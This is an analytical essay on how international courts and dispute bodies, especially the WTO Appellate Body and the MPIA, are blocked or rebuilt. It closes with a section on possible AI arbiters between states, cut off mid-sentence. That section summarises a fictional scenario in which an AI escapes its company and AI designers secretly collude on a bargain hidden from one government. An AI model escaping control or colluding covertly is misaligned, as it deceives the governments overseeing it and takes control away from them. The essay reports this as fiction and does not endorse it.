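The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires a larger majority to elect its judges: two-thirds of the members present and voting. The first election, in 2003, took 33 rounds to fill 18 seats. Members try to choose the prosecutor by consensus, but can elect one by absolute majority if that fails. They did this in February 2021, electing Karim Khan on the second ballot with 72 votes. If the rules had required consensus, a single member could have kept the post empty. The United States has no vote in these elections and has used sanctions to put pressure on the judges instead.

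### An outside appointer and money paid in advance

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has only two member states, so it cannot fill its seats through an election with many voters. When the two governments set it up in 1981, they adopted arbitration rules under which an outsider, called the appointing authority, fills a seat if they cannot agree. The appointing authority also decides whether a judge must step down for bias. The first appointing authority was Charles Moons, the president of the Dutch Supreme Court.

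In January 1982 Iran announced that it had lost confidence in Nils Mangård, a Swedish judge in one of the neutral seats, and that he was therefore disqualified. Moons ruled that Iran had not made a valid challenge, and Mangård stayed. In September 1984 two of Iran's own judges physically attacked Mangård at the tribunal. Hearings stopped, and the United States asked Moons to remove both men. Iran replaced them before he ruled, and the tribunal resumed work. Moons also chose a new president when the first one left that year. If the two governments had needed to agree on every neutral judge, either could have closed the tribunal by refusing.

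Successful American claims were paid from a foreign bank account, known as the security account, that started with $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets. Under the settlement, as quoted by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, the account was to be used "for the sole purpose of securing payment of, and paying, claims against Iran". Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

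From late 1992 Iran let the balance stay below that level. The United States asked the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal to order Iran to refill the account, and in December 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been breaking its promise to do so. But the account had already paid most of the private American claims by the time Iran stopped refilling it, so the initial deposit proved much more reliable than the promise to add to it later.

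Iran had no equivalent account for its claims against Americans. In 1992 an American appeals court refused to enforce an award that Iran had won against the aircraft engine maker Avco. The tribunal did not hold the US government responsible for the loss until 1998. Either side could have insisted on a deposit from the other, but only Iran had assets frozen in the other's banks when they signed.

Iran and the United States still argue before the tribunal. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* describes a case in which Iran accused the United States of breaking the 1981 settlement. American lawyers replied that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction over much of the complaint and that the clause Iran relied on was only a "general political commitment". The United States could have refused to take part, but it made these objections to the judges instead.

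### How North America repaired its panels

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, had a default rule that failed because it depended on consensus. Panels of five were supposed to settle disputes between the governments of Canada, Mexico and the United States. If a government did not choose its panellists in time, the parties were to draw them by lot from a roster of up to 30 people. But the three governments had to agree by consensus on the roster's members, and they never completed it, so there were no names to draw.

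In August 2000 Mexico asked for a NAFTA panel to decide how much sugar it could sell in the United States. The United States did not appoint panellists, and the panel never met. Mexico then taxed soft drinks made with anything other than cane sugar, which hurt American producers of corn syrup. The United States challenged the tax at the WTO, where appeals still worked, and won in 2006. Mexico had argued that the dispute belonged under NAFTA, but the WTO's judges held that they could not decline the case. In 26 years, three NAFTA panels ruled on disputes of this kind, none after 2001.

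The original text of the USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, kept the consensus rule. Democrats in the US House of Representatives wanted the agreement's labour and environmental promises to be enforceable, and the three governments amended it in December 2019. Each government now nominates up to ten people for the roster of panelists. If the three cannot agree on a roster within a month, it includes everyone they nominated. If the defending government refuses to take part in drawing lots for a panel's chair, the government that brought the case can choose the chair from the roster.

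The repair worked. By the end of 2024, five panels had ruled under the new agreement, more than under NAFTA and in a fraction of the time. The United States was the defendant in two of these disputes and lost both. One was about how carmakers should calculate the North American share of a car's parts, which decides whether the car avoids tariffs. A panel ruled for Canada and Mexico in December 2022, but two years later the United States had still not changed its method. Canada and Mexico were entitled to retaliate but did not. The United States could not prevent a ruling as it had in the sugar dispute, so they at least had an official finding that they were right.

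### Snapback, a veto in reverse

The Security Council tried a default rule in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and suspended UN sanctions for as long as the deal held. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution therefore set up a procedure known as snapback. A party to the deal could complain that Iran was seriously in breach, and the Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the suspension. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. The United States, Britain or France could veto the continuation, and Russia could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Russia and China voted for this arrangement.

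The first attempt to use snapback failed because states disagreed about who could trigger it. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members replied that the United States could not do so because it was no longer a party to the deal. The Trump administration declared the sanctions restored anyway, almost everyone ignored the declaration, and President Biden withdrew it.

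Britain, France and Germany were still parties when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. In September a draft to continue the suspension got only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a delay, and RFE/RL (2025) reports that nine members voted against it and two abstained. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time on 27 September. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyansky, denied that any snapback had taken place or ever would.

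Russia and China argue that the European notice was legally flawed and therefore void. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) describes their view that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the UN sanctions ended for good. The Europeans reply that the procedure was complete three weeks earlier. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they maintain that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired. The European reading fits the text better, because the resolution made the sanctions return unless the Council decided otherwise, and it did not. But the drafters had named nobody to rule on whether a notice was valid, so Russia and China could act on their own reading, as the other members had in 2020.

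The disagreement mattered most for the bodies that were supposed to supervise the sanctions.

| What snapback restored | What it needed next | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions themselves, including an arms embargo and asset freezes | Nothing from the Council; governments must apply them | In force according to most Council members; Russia and China disagree |
| A committee of Council members to oversee them | Agreement on a chair | Formally restored but without a chair |
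| A panel of experts to investigate violations | Consensus on its members, then renewal after a year | Never staffed; its mandate ended in September |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts for the panel, but the Council never approved them, Lederer reports. Members have to agree on the experts by consensus, as Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, so Russia and China could block them without a veto. The panel therefore still had no experts when Russia and China voted to end it that September. On 10 September, a week before the vote, they had also opposed a Western call to get the committee working again (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)).

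In March 2026 they tried to block a Council discussion of the committee, but the Council overruled them by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions, Dawn reported. The vote was procedural, so no veto applied.

The sanctions have had some effect, since the EU and Britain quickly restored their own measures against Iran. But the United States accuses Russia of ignoring the arms embargo, including by giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 (VOA). Without a panel of experts, no UN investigator can confirm or reject the accusation. Resolution 2231 protected the legal effect of the sanctions against a veto, but a single objection could still block the appointment of the experts who would monitor them. The resolution could have named an outside official to appoint the experts if the Council failed to agree. Russia and China might not have voted for that in 2015, when they probably saw snapback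 as a threat that nobody would need to carry out.

### The vote that WTO members have not taken

WTO members may already have the power to fill the Appellate Body's seats without American consent. Article IX:1 of the WTO's founding agreement requires them to keep deciding by consensus, but to vote when they cannot reach it. Generally, each member has one vote and a simple majority is enough. The 132 members that want the seats filled are about four-fifths of the membership.

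The legal difficulty with appointing judges by vote is a footnote under which members meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body may decide only by the rules of the dispute settlement treaty, which require consensus. That treaty also has the Dispute Settlement Body appoint the judges. Supporters of a vote would therefore have members meet as the Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest body, or as the General Council, which acts for it between conferences. The Ministerial Conference can decide any matter under the WTO's main trade agreements, and *Tensions Between Consensus and Voting in WTO Decision-Making*, by the law firm Steptoe, finds that this power gives a clear legal basis for appointing judges by majority. Pan's *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* reaches the same conclusion about the General Council from the customary rules for interpreting the founding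 treaties of international organisations.

On the other side, Vidigal (2019), in *Living Without the Appellate Body*, calls such attempts "legally fragile and politically unwarranted". The drafters gave appointments to one body and deliberately excluded voting there. The exclusion would have little purpose if the same governments could avoid it by meeting as a different body. Supporters can answer that the founding agreement prevails where it conflicts with the dispute settlement treaty, and that members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise. Both readings are defensible, so every government that lost an appeal could claim that the judges had no right to hear it.

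Politics, more than law, has probably kept members from voting. Peter Van den Bossche, whose seat on the Appellate Body has been empty since 2017, writes that members avoid votes because they value consensus highly. One of the few votes they have taken was in 1996, on letting Ecuador join (Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*). Many governments want judges appointed but also want to keep their own power to block decisions. India, for example, has used consensus to stop new agreements that most other members supported. A majority that appointed judges over American objections could later outvote India on something else.

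South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) defends consensus for this kind of reason. It notes that changing the consensus rule would require every member's acceptance, and that members cannot avoid this requirement by adopting a new interpretation. A vote on appointments would not face that barrier, because the agreement already allows one, but it would set a precedent that many of the 132 might regret.

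Members also fear that the United States might respond to a vote by refusing to recognise the judges, withholding its dues, or leaving the WTO. This was a stronger argument against voting in 2019 than it is now, because the United States has since raised tariffs on most of its trading partners regardless of WTO rules. A vote would immediately stop losing governments from avoiding a binding result by appealing, even if the United States rejected the whole procedure, because reverse consensus covers both appeal rulings and retaliation. But when Steptoe wrote, after years of blocked appointments, no member had openly invoked majority voting. The 132 have kept asking for consensus since, apparently because they would rather leave the court empty than risk losing their own right to object.

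### An investment court designed after the Appellate Body

Governments creating a new body can choose a different rule. Foreign investors often bring claims against states before arbitrators picked for a single case, and different arbitrators can read the same clause differently. A working group of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) is therefore designing a permanent tribunal for these disputes and a separate one for appeals. The United States, China and Russia all attended its meeting in March 2026, but attending does not commit a state to join. Singapore has already offered to host the permanent tribunal (Lum, 2026, *Singapore will bid to host international tribunal for investor-state disputes*).

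UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent appellate tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025) avoids much of what went wrong at the WTO. A committee of judges and lawyers would first check whether candidates were qualified. Member states would then elect the judges by secret ballot and a two-thirds majority, voting again until they had filled every seat. Judges would serve a single term, provisionally nine years, so no government could punish them by refusing them a second. They would finish appeals they had begun, and only their fellow judges could remove them, by a three-quarters vote. For other decisions, including the budget, members would seek consensus and, if that failed, could decide by a four-fifths majority.

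A single ordinary member could not stop any of this, but a group could. If 60 states joined and all of them voted, an election would need 40 votes, so 21 states could block it. Blocking a budget would take only 13. The EU could cast one vote for each of its member states that had joined. If all 27 joined, the EU alone could block an election until the total number of votes reached 81, and a budget until it reached 135.

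The number of members at the start therefore matters. At the March meeting, some governments wanted the tribunal to open after 10 to 30 states had ratified, and others wanted 60, 75 or more (UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026)). Even with 75 members, the EU could have enough votes to leave every seat empty. The EU has strong reasons to want the tribunal to work now, but its support could fade, as US support for the Appellate Body did after 1994.

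The draft has no holdover rule to keep judges in office until members replace them. Once an investor or a state registered an appeal, the original award would not be binding until the appeal ended. If enough states blocked elections for long enough, a losing government could appeal to a tribunal with no judges, as governments now do at the WTO. A holdover rule would make this much less likely. The drafters could also let an award become final if nobody formed a panel to hear the appeal within a fixed time.

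The plans for funding are better. In March the group agreed that fees from the parties to each case should be the main source of income once the tribunal was busy, with members' contributions filling any gap. A government that stopped paying its dues would then do less harm. The delegates saw the effects of a funding shortage on the first day of their meeting, when they had no interpreters because the UN in Vienna was short of cash. But fees would not help much in the first years, when the tribunal would have few cases and depend on its members for most of its budget.

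*Accountability Without Paralysis*, a 2026 journal article on the farewell speeches of Appellate Body judges, argues that protecting judges is not enough. It recommends giving governments several smaller ways to object, starting with a ruling's interpretation of the law, so that they do not attack the whole court. The draft statute includes one such way, a joint interpretation by the member states that would bind the judges. WTO members also have the formal power to correct their judges, but in practice they need consensus to use it. Most investment treaties have only two parties, which should find it easier to agree on what their treaty means.

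The amendment rule is the weakest part of the draft. A change to the statute would take effect only after every member had ratified it, so one government could stop the others from fixing a fault found later. Delegates noticed this in March and asked for alternatives, including a rule like the UN Charter's, under which two-thirds of members can bind the rest. The Charter also requires particular members to agree, and the investment tribunal would be better off without that condition. IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* describes how much the group still has to settle, including which disputes the tribunals would hear.

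## Rebuilding without the blocking member, and the record of survival

Some WTO members have set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) to hear one another's appeals, as a replacement for the disabled Appellate Body. WTO members have not tried to fill the Appellate Body's seats by a vote. The MPIA has produced binding rulings between governments that joined it, including one against China. The United States did not join, so the arrangement cannot bind it.

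### An appeal stage built on Article 25

Article 25 of the WTO's dispute settlement treaty lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration if both agree, without approval from other members. The award binds them without a vote to adopt it, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply. *Institutional innovation in response to backlash* (Pelc 2024) reports that governments had used the article only once before 2020, on a factual question in the dispute over US copyright law. The drafters were not thinking of appeals, but their wording does not rule them out.

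Governments that join the MPIA promise not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it has no judges. They also promise to sign an arbitration agreement in any dispute with another participant, within 60 days of the panel's creation. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, describes the steps that follow. The panel works as usual and gives its final report to the two parties. Either party can then make the panel suspend its work before it circulates the report to all WTO members. This keeps the report out of the ordinary procedure, where the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body even though it has no judges to hear the case. Either party then has 20 days to appeal to the arbitrators, who must issue their award within 90 days of the appeal.

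Three arbitrators, chosen at random from a pool of ten, hear each appeal. The participants agreed on the first pool by consensus in July 2020, and an updated one took effect in June 2025. Under the founding text, two arbitrators of the same nationality may not hear the same case, and a party can exclude any arbitrator whose government has not joined. The United States emptied the Appellate Body under the same consensus rule, so one participant could in principle prevent the others from renewing the pool. It would have little reason to, because a government that dislikes the arrangement can leave.

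The arbitrators may also discuss an appeal with the rest of the pool to keep their rulings consistent. *The New "Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement"* (2020), a post on a trade-law blog, quotes the clause. An earlier agreement between the EU and Canada would have gone further by treating awards like Appellate Body reports when interpreting WTO law. The MPIA's founders dropped this provision, perhaps because of American objections to precedent.

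The promise to use the MPIA is only political, so if a participant broke it and appealed to the empty Appellate Body, the others would have no formal grounds for a complaint. This worried some observers at the start. But by mid-2023 panels had begun work in eight disputes between participants, and the parties had signed an arbitration agreement on time in all eight.

A less obvious weakness is that the MPIA relies on the WTO's ordinary budget to pay its arbitrators and on WTO staff to assist them. In 2020 the United States objected to this use of the budget and called the MPIA an "ersatz Appellate Body". Pelc writes that the United States could have fought much harder in the WTO's budget committee. It might still do so. The participants could probably pay the arbitrators themselves, since the EU's members paid 31 per cent of all contributions to the WTO in 2023 and the United States under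 12 per cent. They would find it harder to replace the staff's experience.

### Who has joined

Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the MPIA to 62 WTO members and 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 member states. If the EU and its member states are counted as one, there are 35 participants, including China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Australia and Mexico. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Türkiye have stayed out.

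The MPIA's membership is growing faster than the trade it covers, because most of the large traders willing to join have already done so. MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025) reports that the arrangement already covered 59.5 per cent of world trade when Vietnam joined in October 2025. The proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats has more than twice as many sponsors as the MPIA has participants, and some governments evidently find it easier to ask for judges every month than to promise to obey arbitrators now.

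The trade figure also overstates how much trade the arrangement protects. If it counts all of participants' trade, it includes trade with the United States and other outsiders, which the MPIA does not protect. Suppose participants account for 60 per cent of world trade and choose their partners in proportion to size. Only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of world trade would then be between two participants. Neighbours trade more with each other than this assumes, so the true share is uncertain, but it must be well below 60 per cent.

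Pelc tested what makes governments join by comparing every WTO member's trade measures with every other member's. Governments were more likely to join if other participants had many harmful measures that they might want to challenge. Having many such measures of their own did not make them less likely to join. Japan had the highest predicted probability of joining among the countries that had stayed out in 2020, and it joined in 2023. The United States' trade profile differed from the typical participant's, which suggests that it would gain little from stronger enforcement even if it had no objection to the judges.

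### Every award so far

Arbitrators have decided three appeals under Article 25, two of them under the MPIA. The first, outside the MPIA, was over the EU's challenge to Turkish rules that favoured locally made medicines. Türkiye, which has not joined the MPIA, agreed to similar arbitration for this case. It had its own complaint pending against the EU over steel, and the two governments accepted the same terms for both disputes. In July 2022 the arbitrators ruled mainly for the EU and rejected Türkiye's argument that the rules protected public health. So a government can refuse to commit to arbitration in general and still accept it in a particular case when it stands to gain from the other side accepting it too.

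The MPIA's first award, on 21 December 2022, concerned anti-dumping duties that Colombia had imposed on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The arbitrators reversed one of the panel's findings against Colombia and upheld three. They took 74 days, while the last 20 appeals filed with the Appellate Body had taken an average of 360. Their award was 39 pages long, compared with an average of 112 for the Appellate Body's last ten reports.

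The arbitrators applied the anti-dumping agreement's clause on permissible readings by asking whether someone using the normal rules of interpretation could have reached Colombia's reading, even if the arbitrators themselves would have chosen another. *No Small Fry* (2026) argues that this approach rests on incompatible claims and would not settle the old quarrel over zeroing. It also finds too little evidence to conclude that the MPIA will preserve the right to appeal.

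Colombia accepted the award but took more than three years to comply. In October 2025 a panel found that Colombia's first attempt still broke the rules, and the country revoked the duties only in March 2026. The European Commission's *Access to Colombia's frozen fries market restored for EU exporters* (2026) calls this the first MPIA dispute to reach full compliance and puts the affected exports at €19.3 million a year. That is a tiny sum for the EU, so although the case was a good test of the procedure, it hardly tested whether a powerful government would give up something it cared about.

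China's case was harder. It concerned standard-essential patents, which cover technology that every maker of, say, a 5G phone must use. Chinese courts had issued anti-suit injunctions, which barred patent owners from pursuing related lawsuits in other countries. The EU complained in February 2022 that its companies could not enforce their European patents in European courts. According to Miyaoka (2025), a lawyer who summarised the case for a study group of Japan's trade ministry, the panel treated the injunctions as a Chinese policy that the EU could challenge, but held that the WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, obliged China only to protect patents within its own territory.

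The arbitrators reversed this on 21 July 2025. They found the policy inconsistent with the TRIPS provisions on patent owners' rights, read together with Article 1, which requires members to give effect to the agreement (JD Supra's *EU v China*). On this reading, a government must also not frustrate the protection that other members give.

The award drew the same kind of criticism that the United States makes of the Appellate Body. Syam (2026), in *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance*, warns that governments could use the new principle against legitimate public-interest policies that happen to affect patents abroad. Francisco Hernández Fernández, in a paper whose abstract appears in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026), reads the principle more narrowly, as a ban on measures that materially frustrate another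 member's system. The narrower reading is more convincing, but the wording of TRIPS does not settle it, and arbitrators who replace the Appellate Body still have to interpret the vague clauses that caused trouble for its judges.

The award's effect on China is also unclear. Rouse's *Chinese SEP practices under WTO challenge* reports that Chinese courts became reluctant to issue such injunctions after the EU complained, three years before the award. The courts went on setting worldwide royalty rates, sometimes for patents registered outside China. The EU has challenged this too, and the WTO set up a panel on 19 March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel*. That dispute was still pending in October. China did take part in the appeal, though, and did not use the empty Appellate Body to escape the ruling, as it had in a dispute with the United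 States.

An appeal arrangement can also affect governments that never use it. In disputes between participants, Canada settled with Australia over wine, and Costa Rica let members adopt a panel report in Mexico's favour over avocados without appealing. To look for a wider effect, Pelc examined the number of trade measures that pairs of countries imposed on each other over time. He found that participants introduced fewer harmful measures against fellow participants, and that this effect grew over the years. This is encouraging, but the governments chose to join, and those that intended to treat each other well may have been more likely to join. The MPIA had issued only one award when Pelc wrote.

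### No hold over the United States

In a dispute between the United States and an MPIA participant, whichever side loses before the panel can still appeal into the void. The MPIA therefore does not help small countries challenge American tariffs, which is when they most need a court.

The EU tried to make up for this with a law that, since February 2021, has let it retaliate against governments that block an EU victory by appealing to the empty court. Pelc thinks such retaliation would break WTO rules, because the EU would not wait for permission. The threat of retaliation is also useful mainly to large economies, since a country like Cambodia could not deter the United States this way.

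Robert Howse, in an article for IISD, suggests turning the temporary arrangement into a permanent appeal tribunal that would let the United States opt out or accept jurisdiction case by case. Other governments might come to treat its rulings as authoritative, as they do the World Court's, even though most great powers do not let that court judge them. This seems a realistic ambition for trade law. It would leave the United States outside, but American policy would no longer determine whether other countries have a court.

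### Three other ways round a block

| Replacement | What one state had blocked | How the others proceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons attribution team, 2018 | Renewal of the UN's Syrian inquiry | A two-thirds vote in another organisation |
| North Korea sanctions monitoring team, 2024 | Renewal of the UN's expert panel | Eleven governments acted on their own |
| Protocol 14 bis, 2009 | Reform of the European Court of Human Rights | A treaty that bound only states that ratified it |

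After Russia's vetoes ended the Syrian inquiry, the United Kingdom proposed that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) should name the attackers itself. OPCW members try to decide by consensus, but can act by a two-thirds majority if they don't reach it. On 27 June 2018 they adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24. Russia voted against it and argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. That November Russia also opposed the OPCW's budget, which passed by 99 votes to 27.

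By early 2024 the new attribution team had issued four reports. It held Syrian government forces responsible for five attacks and Islamic State for one. In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. But the team lacked the Security Council's backing, and Syria under Bashar al-Assad refused to let it in. Russia could still veto any Council sanctions based on the team's findings, but it could no longer prevent the findings themselves. It remained a member of the OPCW.

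No such organisation was available for North Korea. In October 2024, five months after the UN panel closed, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight of their partners announced a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. In its first report, in May 2025, the team said that North Korea had shipped up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition to Russia in 2024. The old panel had also depended heavily on governments for its evidence, so its closure reduced the available information less than one might expect.

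The monitoring team lacks the old panel's neutrality. The UN panel's eight experts included one from Russia and one from China, so a finding that all of them signed was hard to dismiss. The new team consists entirely of American allies and partners, which gives governments that distrust Washington an easy reason to ignore it. However, Russia can no longer delay or soften the reports. The United States helped build this replacement while it kept the Appellate Body's seats empty, so the same state can block one enforcement body and help rebuild another, depending on whose conduct is under examination.

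Protocol 14 bis had a narrower purpose. The European Court of Human Rights was receiving far more complaints than it could decide, and Protocol 14 of 2004, which also gave its judges single nine-year terms, would have let it work faster. One judge instead of three could have rejected a hopeless complaint, and three instead of seven could have decided a case that repeated an earlier one. Every party to the European Convention had to ratify the change. By the end of 2006 all had done so except Russia, whose parliament refused.

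States that reform a court without a blocking member can rebuild only the parts of its work that can be divided among the members. In May 2009 the other states opened a second protocol that contained only the two faster procedures. It took effect that October and applied only to complaints against states that accepted it. More than a quarter of the court's roughly 119,000 pending cases at the end of 2009 were against Russia, and these stayed under the old rules. The single terms for judges also had to wait, because a judge cannot serve one length of term for Germany and another for Russia.

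Russia ratified the original protocol in February 2010, and Protocol 14 bis lapsed when the original took effect in June. By the time it ratified, Russia was blocking little except the handling of complaints against itself. It had also received assurances about how the court would use the new procedures, so the workaround may not deserve much credit for the ratification.

Some replacements fail. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, European governments built a payment channel called INSTEX to let companies trade with Iran without dollars. It achieved almost nothing, because European banks feared American penalties. Pelc compares it with the MPIA, which has done much better. The MPIA's arbitrators need two consenting governments and a modest budget, while INSTEX needed private companies that the United States could punish.

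### What kills international organisations

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) tracked some 560 organisations that governments had created since 1815 and found that more than a third had died. Her *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021) reports that outside shocks such as wars were a leading cause. Organisations that were young, had few members or lacked a central structure were the most likely to die.

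Counting only formally dissolved organisations misses those that exist only on paper. Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined whether international economic organisations were still active between 1948 and 2013. About 52 per cent were working, 10 per cent were dead, and 38 per cent were what Gray calls zombies, which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. The more active organisations could attract capable staff and had more freedom to make policy.

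In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order*, Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021) found that organisations with larger secretariats were more likely to survive. They used survival analysis, which estimates how a feature changes an organisation's chance of dying in any given year, given that it has lasted that long. They attribute the result to officials having both the means and the motive to adapt their organisation when governments turn against it. This is plausible, but governments also give more staff to organisations they value, and would keep those alive anyway. The same doubt applies to Gray's finding about capable staff.

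*Hello, Goodbye* (Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, 2019) found about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year in total. States left more often when their foreign-policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when other states had already left. Nationalism at home did not explain the withdrawals well. The 2026 departures from the International Criminal Court look like states following one another out, although American pressure is an obvious alternative explanation.

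The WTO should be safe by all these measures. It is over 30 years old, has 166 members and employs several hundred officials in an attractive city, and the United States has not withdrawn. These advantages may well have helped the organisation survive, but they did not help the Appellate Body, because officials can adapt procedures and look for allies but cannot appoint judges. The WTO disbanded the Appellate Body's own secretariat once there were no judges to assist.

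The studies could hardly have detected this, because they count whole organisations. A dataset that lists the WTO as surviving has no separate entry for its Appellate Body, and a count of withdrawals omits a member that stays and refuses consensus. The data also miss the closure of the Southern African tribunal, because the organisation that closed it still exists. Gray's zombies come closer to capturing this, but they are economic organisations that mostly decayed through neglect, without a powerful member working to stop them.

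Better data would be of limited help. Governments have created perhaps two dozen permanent international courts, and only a handful have faced determined opposition from a member or outsider far stronger than the rest. With so few cases, statistics cannot separate the effect of a voting rule from that of the particular dispute.

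## What an AI arbiter would depend on

Nobody has built an AI arbiter for states, and the two governments best placed to build one, the United States and China, are discussing something far more modest. In May 2026 they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations (for the Chinese account, see Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next session of the dialogue was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

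US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would use their talks to compare ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent spoke, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. A warning channel cannot judge a dispute, and governments that want human judgment in command are some way from letting an AI arbiter overrule them.

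### Two arguments and a story

The speculative forum essay built on Buck Shlegeris's idea goes furthest, because it would give AI systems control of weapons. It argues that rival states lack an enforcer that can punish cheating and also check each side's secrets without leaking them. The essay expects armies and economies to run largely on AI by then, so leaders would not have to trust an unfamiliar machine. The systems they already rely on would negotiate the deal and explain why it beats the alternative. Small agreements would come first and grow, perhaps quickly, into a permanent settlement.

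But a leader who trusts a national AI system may not trust one that a rival helped to train. And if small agreements do tend to become permanent, a government that dislikes the likely settlement has a good reason to refuse the first agreement.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues more carefully, and about what would be possible rather than what is likely. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that institutions run by such systems could pursue a fixed set of goals, such as enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years. Digital error correction would preserve the goals exactly, and copies in many places would survive local disasters. In a hard case, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system or let many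 systems with slightly different histories vote.

They attach two large conditions. First, somebody must solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Second, for the institution to last that long, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Without that backing, they claim only that the institution would keep to its goals until an outside force stopped it. Every court in the earlier sections lacked such backing.

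Consensus-1 comes from a fictional scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Three AI systems design it: one that is loyal to the United States, one that runs much of China's AI research, and one that has escaped from an American company. Consensus-1 publicly enforces an AI arms control treaty, but it also secretly enforces a bargain among its designers that gives the two disloyal systems three-quarters of outer space. A few top American officials know about the bargain, but the Chinese government does not.

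Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and its designers expect to need nearly a year to make enough special chips that can run nothing else. For the first few months, before inspectors have subtler ways to check what data centres are doing, the treaty's members shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says that events in the story move a bit too fast and turn out a bit too well. The story shows one way joint construction could go wrong, since governments that cannot understand the design have to rely on AI systems to check it. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence that anyone could build such a system.

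### Plan A, a deal without an arbiter

The same group, the AI Futures Project, has also written *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, a proposal in which no machine judges between states for at least the first decade. It is written as a story but presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. There is no central regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the other is doing.

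Under the deal described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing, either by using kill switches or by attacking new data centres built in third countries, where an attack is less likely to start a war.

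Plan A says little about how the two governments would settle a disagreement before resorting to the kill switch. In one 2031 episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators accept this, but American regulators want it banned, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that agreements are supposed to limit this kind of bargaining, citing WTO dispute settlement as an example. It argues that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what happens between a complaint and the kill switch. It also doubts that the gap is easy to fill, because a tiebreaker that suits Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

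One of the planners replied that they had debated how much structure to include, that muddling through with full transparency would still improve on the present, and that they would gladly adopt a better procedure. This reply is partly fair. A determined member was able to disable the WTO's procedures too, and Plan A at least has no judges whose appointments a member could block. But the critique is right about the order of events, since governments would want to see the procedure before they accepted the kill switches.

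Plan A also ends with something close to an AI arbiter. Around 2040, once people are very sure that their AI systems are aligned, they give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons. Presidents still make policy, but the AI system that controls the missiles would block a leader who tried to launch them for no reason.

### The case that nobody could disable it

None of these texts compares an AI arbiter with the Appellate Body, but together they suggest a hopeful argument:

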